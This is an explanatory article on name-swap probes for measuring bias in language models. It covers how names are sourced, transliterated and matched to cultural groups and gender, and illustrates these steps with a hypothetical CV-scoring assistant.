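# Personal names as bias probes in language technology: sourcing, transliterating and matching them to language and gender

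## What a name probe is and what it can show

A name probe is a test for bias in language technology. The tester takes a text that contains a person's name, such as a CV, a patient's case notes or a message to a chatbot, changes only the name, and compares the outputs. Most systems tested today are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue or answer the text they receive. The method relies on the social information in names, from which a reader can often guess the bearer's gender and sometimes their ethnicity, religion or home region. A model trained on human writing may have learned the same associations, and they may affect its output where they should not.

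The names in a probe form its name list. Each name has a label for its cultural group and usually a second label for gender. The cultural group is the nationality, ethnicity, religion or language community that the tester wants the name to signal.

In an invented example, a company uses a language model to score CVs from 0 to 100. Its recruiters work in English and in Russian, and its applicants have Anglo-American, Russian and Chinese names. The company wants to know whether the name at the top of a CV affects the score.

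### One text, many names

The simplest probe of this CV-scoring assistant needs one CV, say that of an accountant with eight years of experience. The tester submits it again and again under different names. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the tester runs each name several times and averages the scores. The estimated gap between group A and group B is then the mean over the names of A minus the mean over the names of B:

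$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A}\bar{y}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j \in B}\bar{y}_j$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of names in the two groups, and $\bar{y}_i$ is the average score of the CV under name $i$. Suppose three Anglo-American names average 74, 72 and 73, and three Chinese names average 71, 73 and 69. The group means are 73 and 71, so the gap is 2 points. But a tester who had tried only the second name in each group would have reported a gap of one point in the opposite direction. When the output is a yes or a no, $y$ is 1 or 0, each mean is a rate, and the gap is a difference in percentage points.

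A difference in means can also miss a name's effects when they go in opposite directions and cancel out. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, but the evaluative wording shifted slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes of the distribution. In a simulated hiring process, these shifts made decisions unstable in both directions instead of steadily harming one group.

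### From job applications to language models

The best-known name-swap experiment predates language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés between July 2001 and May 2002. They took first names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979 and chose those with the highest distinctiveness, which is how much more common a name is in one group than in the others. They then asked people on the street in Chicago, 30 per name, what race they associated with it. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not identify them as Black names, although both were distinctively Black in the birth records.

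Most employers got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and one résumé in each pair was randomly assigned a Black-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. The gap of 3.20 percentage points was about equal to the effect of eight extra years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for applicants with White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for those with Black-sounding names.

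Language researchers used the same name swap to test models instead of employers, though not always in a hiring task. In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) had two copies of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, talk to each other, with one copy opening by giving a name from a list. When the second copy's first reply contained the phrase "real name", the name was a Black-associated one 96% of the time. The gender effect was stronger for lists of more strongly gendered names. A classifier that guesses gender from conversation did 0.15 percentage points better than chance for names that lean only weakly towards one gender, and 1.53 points better for names that belong almost exclusively to one.

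*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on hiring decisions, giving each 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name. With GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. Both candidates got the same answer in the remaining pairs, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The thirteen models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names. The largest was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024).

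Other recent probes have found less evidence of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models the same pain cases with the patient's race and sex either stated outright or implied by a name. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction.

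Both hiring studies tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names, while Vohra and Ravikiran detected no gap in results that pool the model with four others. The two teams also used different name lists, candidate profiles and questions. Any of these differences, or the pooling, could explain the disagreement, so a statement that a model "is biased" or "is not biased" by name means little without the names, profiles and questions used to test it.

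### What names mark

All of these experiments used American names, in which the given name usually signals gender and the given name and surname together may signal ethnicity. A guide from the W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, describes some of the many naming systems that work differently. A Russian full name has a given name, a patronymic (a name formed from the father's given name) and a family name, and the endings of the last two normally show the person's sex as well, as in Boris Nikolayevich Yeltsin and his wife, Naina Iosifovna Yeltsina. In Chinese, the family name comes first and no space follows it, as in 毛泽东 (Mao Zedong). Icelanders mostly have a patronymic where an English speaker expects a surname, so Björk Guðmundsdóttir means Björk, Guðmundur's daughter.

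Societies also differ in what their names mark. Nearly all European naming systems, and most others, give boys and girls different names, according to *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a review of how language researchers use names. South Indian names often mark caste. The name Madurai Mani Iyer, for example, consists of a town, a given name and a caste name. A full Arabic name can include the names of a father, a grandfather and a place of origin. Religious names are shared across countries, so Muhammad indicates religion fairly well but nationality poorly. Names can also hint at age and social class.

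In a test of the CV-scoring assistant, swapping a name for one from another group therefore changes more than one thing. Replacing Emily Baker with Naina Iosifovna Yeltsina adds a third name and two additional markers of sex. Leaving out the patronymic may make a CV in Russian look less formal than the others. Either choice introduces a confound, a property that varies together with the intended signal, so the tester can mistake its effect for the signal's. Applicants' own choices complicate the swap further, because Chinese people who deal with Westerners often adopt an extra given name. The W3C guide gives the example of a man named Yao Ming who writes his name as Fred Yao Ming, which may be the more realistic version on an English CV.

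### Moving a name between scripts

The assistant works in two alphabets, and one group of its applicants has names from a third script. People often confuse the four terms for what can happen to a name between scripts.

| Term | What happens to the name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transliteration | Rules map its letters or sounds into another script | Ельцин → El'cin |
| Transcription | The rules follow the sound, whatever the spelling | George → Джордж |
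| Romanization | The target is the Latin script | 庄司 → Shōji |
| Translation | A counterpart from the other language replaces it | Пётр → Peter |

The terms overlap. Transcription is transliteration that follows pronunciation. Transliterating George into Russian letter by letter instead would give something like "Георге". Romanization is any transliteration into Latin letters. It can erase differences between names. The W3C guide lists four Japanese family names, 庄司, 庄子, 東海林 and 小路, that all become Shōji.

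Translation produces a different name. Translating Пётр as Peter, an English name, loses the Russian signal that the probe was supposed to carry. Transliteration rules can also produce unrealistic spellings. "El'cin" follows a scholarly system letter by letter, but hardly anyone outside a library catalogue writes it. "Yeltsin" is the attested form, the spelling that people actually use, and a recruiter would expect that kind of spelling on a CV.

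### Studying names, or people through their names

Gautam and colleagues ask researchers to decide whether they are studying names or using names to study people. They consider it acceptable to investigate what a model associates with a name, such as whether it links Marius with the pronoun "he". They consider it only marginally acceptable to use invented people, as when a researcher gives a model made-up characters with women's names and draws conclusions about gender bias. They argue that this doesn't directly harm anyone's dignity but entrenches the folk belief that a name settles a person's gender. They consider it unacceptable to base results about real people on names alone, for example by counting the Madeleines and Mariuses who publish in a field to measure its gender balance, without asking them their gender. Name-based guesses about real people go wrong, and far more often for some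 groups than for others.

The same CV probe can fall under any of these grades, depending on how the tester words the conclusion. "The assistant scores this CV two points lower under these twenty Chinese names" is a claim about names, while "The assistant is biased against Chinese women" is a claim about a group of people, with invented candidates standing in for them. If the company sorted its real applicants by surname and published the average score of its "Chinese applicants", it would be doing what Gautam and colleagues reject. Their middle grade is open to dispute. The harm they describe is diffuse, and companies and regulators care about names mainly because they care about the people who have them. But testers lose little by keeping to the narrower wording, which is also more accurate.

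A name probe measures the response to a name, which is different from the treatment of a population. Bertrand and Mullainathan noted that their own experiment had assigned "only race-specific names", not race, and that the average African-American applicant may not have such a name.

The formula can also misstate the average effect on people, because it gives every name on the list equal weight even though some names are much more common than others. In a hundred years of Israeli population records that Gautam and colleagues cite, the most frequent names made up under 3% of all names but covered 91% of the people. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the CV-scoring assistant takes 2 points off for the Chinese names on the list, but only 40% of the company's Chinese applicants use names like those. The rest apply under names like Fred Yao and lose half a point. The average loss is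 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 points, about half the loss measured by the probe.

### The auditor's reply

An auditor has a good answer to these objections, which is that the assistant's response to the name is how it treats the applicant. The assistant does not know who the applicant is either; it receives a name on a page. If the name "Wang Wei" lowers a CV's score by two points, a real Wang Wei with that CV loses two points, whatever his or her background.

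Some deployed systems have access to users' names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. A name probe can show how a system treats the names on its list in the documents tested. The effect is real for people with those names, even if the list labels the names wrongly.

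A name probe cannot support a claim about how a system treats groups, because a deployed system rarely receives only a name. A real résumé also contains schools, towns, languages and a way of writing, all of which a name probe deliberately holds fixed. Young and Matthews cite work in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after the researchers had removed identifying details. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that, for chatbots, swapping names cannot detect bias that arises from differences in how groups write and what they ask about.

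In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names with other cues that signal group membership in the input, namely dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements of race and gender. They sent 14.8 million requests for advice to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2 and recorded how each cue changed the answers. The changes for Black and White users under the same cue had a correlation of about 0.98, compared with about 0.66 for the same group under different cues. In eight of nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions.

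Names did comparatively well here, since they rarely pointed in the opposite direction from most cues. But they tended to show little or no gap where dialect or an explicit label showed one. An auditor who swaps names and finds no gap therefore can't conclude from that alone that a system treats two populations alike.

What the company learns about its assistant therefore depends heavily on the list of names. The tester has to choose a source for the names, since a birth register, a census and a language model asked for "typical Chinese names" will supply different ones. The tester then has to decide which group each name belongs to, which is not obvious for a Russian citizen with a Korean surname, and which gender it signals, which is hard for Wang Wei in Latin letters. The same applicant can appear as Wang Wei, 王伟 or Ван Вэй, and the instructions around the CV can be in English or Russian.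 The tester also has to decide how many names are enough, because a single pair gave a misleading result in the illustrative scores above.

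## Where the names come from

Most sources of names were created for purposes other than testing language models. A pension office, an electoral roll and a social network each hold the names of the people they cover, in the form those people gave, and anyone missing from the source is also missing from the probe. For the CV-scoring assistant, the tester needs names that Anglo-American, Russian and Chinese accountants aged about thirty might really have.

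### Births, censuses, voters and borrowers

American probes often start from baby names. The Social Security Administration's *Baby Names from Social Security Card Applications* gives the name, year of birth, sex and number of bearers for card applications from 1880 on, under a Creative Commons Zero licence, which allows any use. Coverage is weaker for older people because many of those born before 1937 never applied for a card, according to the agency's *Background information for popular names*. Its *Beyond the Top 1000 Names* explains that, to protect privacy, the agency withholds names with fewer than five bearers. The agency also counts each spelling separately, so Kaitlin, Kaitlyn, Kaitlynn, Katelin, Katelyn, Katelynn and Katlyn are seven names, and a popular name can look rare when parents spell it differently.

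Two other omissions matter more for the CV test. The file has no ethnicity column, so it can't be used to distinguish an Emily, a José and a Wei born in Ohio by ethnicity. It also covers only births in the United States, so it leaves out an accountant who was born in Shanghai and moved to Boston.

The baby-name file does include year of birth. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose birth years that made their invented applicants plausible people in their twenties. A census mixes living people of all ages. The U.S. Census Bureau's *First Name Data From the 2020 Census* accompanied the Bureau's second release of first-name data. The first, after 1990, relied on a follow-up survey instead of the census itself. *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, also from the Bureau, lists 53,615 first names and 156,621 last names, each with at least 100 bearers. The surnames are useful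 because the baby-name file has none.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) points out that the two agencies' lists of common first names for 2020 hardly overlap. One ranks the names of newborns and the other ranks those of the whole population. A tester who searches for "most popular American names" can easily end up with the names of children who are now six, even when the test needs a name for an accountant with eight years of experience, who was probably born around 1996.

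The age a name suggests can affect a model's output. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested five small open models from 2024 by having them fill a blank in a sentence with one of two names. When one name was popular in the 1980s and the other in the 2010s, the Phi, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models favoured the older name, while Llama slightly favoured the newer one. Several of the sentences described adults filing taxes or going to a school reunion, so the older name was often the sensible choice. But a CV probe that uses names typical of older people for one group and of young children for another will measure age along with culture.

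Voter files supply the missing data on ethnicity. Rosenman and colleagues used registration records from six Southern US states to estimate, for more than 136,000 first names, what share of bearers falls into each of five racial and ethnic categories: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other. The records leave out non-citizens, children, adults who never registered and everyone in the other states. The categories are also American. A Russian immigrant who registers to vote in Florida will usually count as White, so these data cannot distinguish the Russian names in the CV test from the Anglo-American ones.

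Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran into this limit when he wanted a group of Arab names. He took the 1,000 most frequent voter names from each of the five columns. He then used a text embedding model, which represents words as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, to find the names closest to phrases such as "Arab person", so the Arab label came from the model rather than the voter data.

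Mortgage records also link names to ethnicity, because US lenders ask applicants for their race and sex. Tzioumis published a list of first names from such records in 2018. Renters, children and people who cannot afford a home do not apply for mortgages, so the list favours the names of older and wealthier people. If a smaller share of one group can buy a home, the selection will also be stricter for that group. Lenders' files are confidential, so other researchers have to rely on the published summary.

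### A worldwide list from a Facebook leak

All of these sources cover only the United States. For names from many countries, researchers often use *First and Last Name Database* (philipperemy, 2018), a free software library by Philippe Remy. It covers 105 countries, including Russia and China, with 730,000 first names and 983,000 last names. It gives each name's popularity rank by country and an estimated gender for each first name.

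The names come from the profiles of 533 million Facebook users. Clark (2021), in *The Facts on News Reports About Facebook Data*, gives the company's account of how the data got out. Facebook's contact importer let users upload their phone's address book to find friends on the site. Before September 2019, scrapers wrote software that imitated the Facebook app, uploaded huge sets of phone numbers and saw which ones matched an account. They then collected the public information on each matching profile. Clark insists that this was scraping, not hacking. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2022), still fined Facebook's parent company €265 million for failing to build data protection into the design of these tools, as European law requires.

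Remy's library carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard free software licence. His documentation adds that lists of names are generally not subject to copyright and advises anyone who wants certainty to ask a lawyer. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which used the library for a probe of 30 countries, cites the same licence. Consent is a bigger problem than copyright, because Remy's software licence is no substitute for the consent of the people in the data. The full download has 491,655,925 rows, each with a first name, last name, gender and country, and the documentation states that every row is a real person.

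How much this matters depends on what data a tester takes. Pawar and colleagues used only first names to avoid identifying anyone, and a list of thirty popular first names per country identifies nobody. But a company that downloads the full file for a fairness audit holds leaked personal data on nearly half a billion people.

The list is also biased by its source, Facebook, where people choose what to call themselves. The library's ten most popular male names in the United States are Jose, David, Michael, John, Juan, Carlos, Luis, Chris, Alex and Daniel. Chris and Alex are everyday forms that would mostly appear in a birth register as Christopher and Alexander. Four of the ten are Spanish names, so a tester who used the United States list as a list of Anglo-American names would mislabel them, including Jose, the most popular name.

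Internet access affects whose names are collected. Pawar and colleagues took the 30 most popular first names in each country, half male and half female, and tested whether a name made a model's suggestions about food, clothing and traditions more specific to that country. Russian and Korean names had large effects on Llama-3.1-8B (2024), while Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names made its suggestions less specific than giving no name. The researchers warn that countries with better internet access are better represented in both the name list and the models' training data, which could explain part of the pattern.

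That can't be the whole explanation, because Ireland is very well connected. A simpler reason is that the most popular names in Ireland or the Philippines are often popular elsewhere too. The study found Mark and James in several countries, and the models associated both names mainly with the United States. Ranking names by popularity doesn't necessarily select the ones that indicate where someone is from.

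The problem is worse for Chinese names because China has blocked Facebook since 2009. The Chinese profiles therefore belong to people who got around the block, live abroad or deal with foreigners. Pawar and colleagues, for example, list Cherry under China. Some Chinese applicants do use such names on an English CV, but Facebook's Chinese users are not a representative sample of people in China.

### Wikidata, web lists and competition rosters

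Wikidata, the free database that supports Wikipedia, has entries for both names and people. *wikidata-person-names*, by a programmer known as EdJoPaTo, is a ready-made snapshot of Wikidata's given and family names for anyone who needs random names. A set like this is convenient, but it shows only that a name exists, not how many people have it.

Testers who instead draw names from Wikidata's biographies get the names of famous people, such as politicians, athletes and scholars, who are not typical of their countries in age, class or sex. Worse, the model may associate a full name with a particular person. If the CV-scoring assistant receives an application under the name Boris Yeltsin, its score may depend mostly on what it has learned about the former president and little on the name being Russian. Combining given names and family names from different people reduces this risk, although some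 combinations will match the names of other famous people.

Web lists of popular names by nationality cover almost any country, but their origins are often the hardest to trace. For *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) needed five female and five male first names for each of 68 nationalities. They combined census reports, Wikipedia and the genealogy website Forebears, and prioritized names with a long history in the country. Where historical records were thin, they added currently popular names.

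That choice affects which names are listed for each nationality. Their male British names include Noah and Oliver, recent favourites for newborns. They also point out that Mohammed is now among the most registered names in the United Kingdom. A list of names British parents choose would have to include it, but a list of names that readers recognise as British would probably leave it out. Many websites don't specify which kind of list they offer. Because the mix of sources differs for each of the 68 countries, some of the differences between nationalities may also be differences between websites.

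*Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026) uses a more unusual source, the rosters of international academic and music competitions, and adds frequent names from population databases. The names cover nine groups, including Russian, Chinese and White American. Native speakers checked that each name was characteristic of its group and gender, and the researchers dropped ambiguous ones. They then paired 100 first names with 50 last names in each group, for 5,000 full names per group and 45,000 in all.

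The native-speaker check is a strength because it catches errors that no frequency table would show, but it does not address class bias. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo acknowledge that national delegates often come from better-off families, and they expect this bias to be about the same for every group. That assumption is optimistic, because many families may be able to afford music lessons and competition coaching in one country, but only rich families in another. The lists would then differ in class as well as ethnicity.

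There is a second difficulty, which they don't discuss. One of their two tasks asked GPT-4o-mini (2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (2024) to predict a person's score in a mathematics competition. If some of the names came from the rosters of such competitions, the models may have seen them in training next to actual results. Mixing first and last names weakens this link, but a model could still associate a distinctive surname with a result. Names should come from a source unconnected with the skill the model is asked to judge, so the CV test should not take its names from a directory of accountants.

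Rosters and biographies are also about identifiable people, some of them young. Gautam and colleagues describe a 2012 study that released the names of language researchers with a binary gender for each. Later studies kept using the file, which misgenders some of these researchers and lists others under names they have given up. Several have spoken publicly about the harm. A name list for a probe can avoid this harm by separating given names from surnames before anyone adds a label.

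### Asking a model for the names

The quickest way to get names is to ask a language model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether models would invest in start-ups whose founders differed in name and university. GPT-4o generated the 36 founder names in June 2025, three women's and three men's for each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma.

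Facchini's reason was that names written by a language model reflect the model's own associations between names, gender and origin. This reasoning has some merit, because a probe is meant to test what happens when a model takes an applicant to be Chinese, and it can't do that if the model doesn't read the name as Chinese. Having the model write the names gives some assurance that it will recognise them, which a birth register can't guarantee. It also avoids using personal records.

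The objection is that the method is circular. A model asked for typical Chinese names returns the names it links most closely with being Chinese, so it treats them as Chinese when the tester feeds them back. Any effect on the score then applies to the model's stereotype of a Chinese name. The list leaves out real names with a weaker link, such as Fred Yao. Smith and Williams found larger gender effects for more strongly gendered names, so a list of stereotypical names may well overstate the average effect on applicants.

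GPT-4o generated the names in Facchini's study, but the study tested different models, namely GPT-4.1 and others from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. The argument for model-written names therefore also requires that all these models share GPT-4o's associations, which nobody checked. Facchini states that neither human raters nor prediction tools validated the perceived gender and origin of the 36 names, unlike in a similar study by Botelho and Wang. This does not affect the main finding, that founders from elite universities received more money, because the profiles stated the university. Conclusions about the origin groups are much less secure, especially for Roma, many of whom have names that are common in the country where they live.

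Model-written names are still useful. If even the most stereotyped names a model writes produce no gap, a gap under ordinary names is less likely, so a null result carries more weight than a positive one. A tester can get the benefit Facchini wanted without the circularity by taking names from a register and then running a perception test, which asks the model under test what it infers from them. The names are known to be real because they come from the register, and the model's answers only show which of them it recognises.

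### Counting names or counting people

Even with a perfect register, the tester must choose whether to give each distinct name or each person an equal chance of being drawn. The results can be very different.

In the Israeli population register that Gautam and colleagues cite, common names, those with more than 100 bearers, made up 2.93% of all names but covered 91% of the people. On average, a common name had about 335 times as many bearers as a rare one.

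If a tester draws 20 names from this register, with an equal chance for each name, the list will have about 0.6 common names on average (20 × 0.0293), and more than half of such lists will have none. If the tester draws 20 people instead, about 18 of them will have common names on average (20 × 0.91).

The two methods also estimate different quantities. Let $d_k$ be the change in the CV's score under name $k$, $n_k$ the number of people with that name, $K$ the number of names and $N$ the number of people. The averages over names and over people are

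$$\bar{d}_{\text{names}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k \qquad\qquad \bar{d}_{\text{people}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, d_k$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant takes off 1 point for every common name and 4 points for every rare one. The average deduction over names is 0.0293 × 1 + 0.9707 × 4, or about 3.9 points. The average over people is 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 4, or about 1.3 points. Both are correct, but a company that wants to know what happens to its applicants needs the average over people.

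Some evidence supports the illustration's assumption that models respond to how common a name is. All five models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested leaned towards the more popular of two names. The researchers drew names with equal probability from the 500 most popular for each decade and sex. This suited their aim of measuring the effect of popularity, but it would be the wrong design for estimating an average over people, because the 500th name was as likely to be drawn as the first.

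Most testers do neither and take the names at the top of a ranking. This keeps rare names out, but the same number of names can cover very different shares of two groups. The ten most common male names cover 16% of American men, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, while the ten most common female names cover a little under 8% of women. Covering a quarter of women takes nearly three times as many names as covering a quarter of men. Some societies, such as the Chuukese of Micronesia, traditionally give each child a unique name, so no name ranks above the others and no short list can represent the group.

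Cut-offs have a similar effect. The census files leave out names with fewer than 100 bearers, which is almost exactly the threshold between common and rare names in the Israeli figures. In Israel, such a cut-off would remove about 97% of names but only 9% of people. Those people are unlikely to be a random sample, because names from small immigrant communities and names with unusual spellings are the most likely to be left out.

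### A source for the CV test

| Source | Who is in it | Who or what is missing | Mark on the list | Licence or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US baby names | People born in the US | Immigrants, ethnicity, very rare names | Birth year | Free for any use |
| US census names | Residents of all ages | Names with under 100 bearers | Mixed generations | Totals only |
| Southern voter files | Registered voters in six states | Non-citizens, other states | American racial categories | Shares per name |
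| Mortgage records | Applicants for home loans | Renters, the young | Wealth | Confidential originals |
| Facebook leak | Users with a profile before late 2019 | People offline or on other networks | Internet access, chosen names | Scraped without consent |
| Wikidata biographies | Notable people | Nearly everyone else | Fame | Free to reuse, but identifiable people |
| Web lists | Often unclear | Often unclear | Baby fashions or national clichés | Differs by site |
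| Competition rosters | Contestants | Most families | Higher class, link to a skill | Identifiable people, some young |
| Model-written names | Nobody in particular | Names the model links weakly to a group | The model's stereotypes | No personal records |

For the CV-scoring assistant, the best choice is birth statistics for all three groups, from years around 1996. The American file can supply the Anglo-American given names once the tester has screened out names that mostly belong to other groups, and the census can supply the surnames. For the other two groups, the tester should look for official figures from Russia and China for the same years and have native speakers check the names. Within each group, the tester should draw given names in proportion to how many people have them.

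Using the same kind of source for every group matters more than finding the best source for each one. If the Anglo-American names came from a birth register and the Chinese names from competition rosters, the two lists would differ in class, and the tester could mistake the effect of class for that of culture. So if figures for the 1990s are unavailable for Russia or China, it would be better to take all three groups' names from another source. The lists that Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo offer to researchers on request cover all three. These lists have a class bias, but it would affect every group in the same direction.

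The Facebook library is a poor choice here because its Chinese names are unrepresentative and a company that handles job applications has little reason to use leaked data. The assistant's own model could write a second list of names, with the results reported separately as responses to the model's stereotypes.

The company also has the names of its own applicants, which no outside researcher can use. It can count how many applicants have a given name that appears on the finished list, without sorting anyone into a group. A low count would show that the list misses names applicants actually submit, such as the English given names of Chinese applicants. People supplied those names to get a job, so the company's data protection officer should approve even this limited use. The list should include a note of its source, country, birth years, cut-off and download date, following Gautam and colleagues'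 advice to document the context of name data.

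## Assigning names to a cultural group

Official birth figures list names by country, but none of the three groups in the CV test matches a country exactly. Russia's figures include Ramil and Aigul, which are common among Tatars, and Magomed, the usual form of Muhammad in Dagestan. Svetlana is also familiar in Kazakhstan and Latvia, where many people speak Russian. "Chinese" could mean citizens of China, or anyone whose family uses Chinese names, including people in Singapore or San Francisco. The tester has to define each group before deciding which names belong to it.

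### Choosing the categories

Every type of category rests on an assumption about names, and most of them cause some trouble in the CV test.

| Category | What it assumes | Trouble in the CV test |
|---|---|---|
| Country | People in one country share one stock of names | Tatar names count as Russian |
| Ethnicity | Names follow descent | Anna Kim, a Russian of Korean descent, fits two groups |
| US race | American categories make sense elsewhere | Russian and Anglo-American names are both White |
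| Religion | A religious name shows its bearer's faith | Maria is a Christian name in two of the groups |
| Caste | A name shows rank in Indian society | It has no equivalent in these groups |
| Language community | Speakers of a language share names across borders | Fred Yao speaks Chinese but uses an English name |

Testers often assign names to cultures by country because name data come sorted that way. Pawar and colleagues treated each of 30 countries as one culture because both the names and the reference facts about food, clothing and customs were organised by country. They acknowledge that this hides minorities, emigrants and peoples who live on both sides of a border.

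American racial categories are backed by good data but work poorly outside the United States. Törnberg put Mei, Sakura and Jisoo, which are Chinese, Japanese and Korean names, into one "Asian" group, so a company can't use his results to learn how a model treats Chinese applicants. Even within the United States, the categories are not entirely stable. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, point out that 6.1% of Americans changed the race and ethnicity they reported between the 2000 and 2010 censuses.

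GlobalBias, a dataset that Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke introduced in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (2024), has a wider range of categories. It has a male and a female group for each of 20 ethnicities, with ten first names per group. Some ethnicities correspond to countries (Japanese, Thai), and others to regions (Nordic, Baltic), a family of languages (Slav) or a continent (African). The CV test's Russian names would fall under Slav, along with Polish and Bulgarian ones. When Siddique and colleagues compared their groups with an American survey of racial stereotypes, they had to drop six of the 20 ethnicities, and none of their groups matched Black Americans.

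A model may also associate names with a different group from the one the labeller intended. Llama 3 8B (2024) associated GlobalBias's English names, male and female, with the descriptions "All-American" and "Mormon". This hardly matters to a company recruiting in Boston, but it would mislead anyone studying how the model treats people from England.

For the CV-scoring assistant, language community is the most useful category. A "Russian" name is one established among Russian speakers, whatever their nationality, and a "Chinese" name is one established among Chinese speakers. "Anglo-American" covers names established among English speakers in the United States. These labels describe names and do not establish the bearers' backgrounds. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, a 2026 dataset on British researchers, similarly warns that the origin inferred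 from an author's name does not recover the author's ethnicity or legal nationality.

### Two scores that can disagree

Once the groups are fixed, the tester can measure how strongly a name belongs to one of them. One measure is the probability that a person with the name belongs to the group. Bayes' rule gives it as

$$P(g \mid n) = \frac{P(n \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_h P(n \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

where $P(n \mid g)$ is the share of group $g$ that has the name $n$, $P(g)$ is the group's share of the population, and the sum runs over all groups $h$. The other measure is distinctiveness, which ignores the sizes of the groups:

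$$D_g(n) = \frac{P(n \mid g)}{P(n \mid \text{not } g)}$$

Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people have a certain name in a group of 6 million, and 4 in every 100,000 have it in a group of 60 million. The name is five times as common in the small group, but most people who have it belong to the large group, which has 2,400 bearers compared with 1,200 in the small group. The probability that a bearer belongs to the small group is therefore 1,200 / 3,600, or one third.

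The two measures are connected through odds:

$$\frac{P(g \mid n)}{1 - P(g \mid n)} = D_g(n) \times \frac{P(g)}{1 - P(g)}$$

In the example, 5 × 6/60 gives odds of 0.5, or one to two. By the same formula, if a tester keeps only names with a probability of at least 90%, or odds of at least nine to one, a name from the small group needs a distinctiveness of at least 90. A name from the large group needs only 0.9, so it can qualify even if it is slightly less common there than in the small group. For example, if a name has 9 bearers per 100,000 people in the large group and 10 per 100,000 in the small one, 5,400 of its 6,000 bearers belong to the large group, which is exactly 90%.

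A single probability threshold therefore admits only a few highly distinctive names for a small group but almost any name for a large one. Kozlowski and colleagues found a corresponding error when they inferred the race of American scientists from their names, with thresholds undercounting Black authors and overcounting White ones. The same threshold was also more reliable for some groups than others. When two coders looked up 300 authors' photographs and CVs, they found many wrong or uncertain labels among names given a 70–79% probability of belonging to a Black author, while Asian labels were largely reliable at every level tested.

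Distinctiveness is the better score for building a name list, because a probe compares the same CV under two names, and the relative sizes of the groups don't affect that comparison. Probability suits questions about people, such as how many of the company's applicants named Lee are likely to be Chinese. In the 2010 US census, 43.8% of the 693,023 people named Lee were Asian, 37.3% White and 16.9% Black. The company can't answer its question directly from these figures, because "Asian" includes Koreans and its applicants are not a sample of the American population.

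The choice of population can greatly change the estimated probability that a person with a given name belongs to a particular group. Kozlowski and colleagues took their first names from Tzioumis's mortgage list, in which 4.2% of people are Black, compared with 12.4% in the census. They corrected for this by multiplying each group's count by the ratio of its census total to its mortgage total. In the mortgage list, 13.5% of people named Doris are Black. Reweighting by the groups' shares in the two sources raises that figure to about 33%.

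Distinctiveness is unreliable for rare names. A name with three bearers in one group and none in another has an infinite ratio, so the tester should also set a minimum frequency. With several groups, it is more useful to compare against the group where the name is next most common, because an average over all the others can hide one group where the name is nearly as common.

### Ways of picking the names

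The simplest method is to pick the most frequent names. Pawar and colleagues did this because language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a common name is more likely to be a single token. A rare name may be split into fragments that have their own associations. Popular names are often shared between countries, so this method also requires checking that the names are distinctive to the group.

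A threshold for assigning names to a group leaves the tester with names that fall below it. Gautam and colleagues explain that assigning these names to the most likely group produces systematic errors, while dropping them changes who is in the data. In a name list for a probe, dropping them is usually the smaller problem, as long as the tester does not present the remaining names as typical of everyone in the group.

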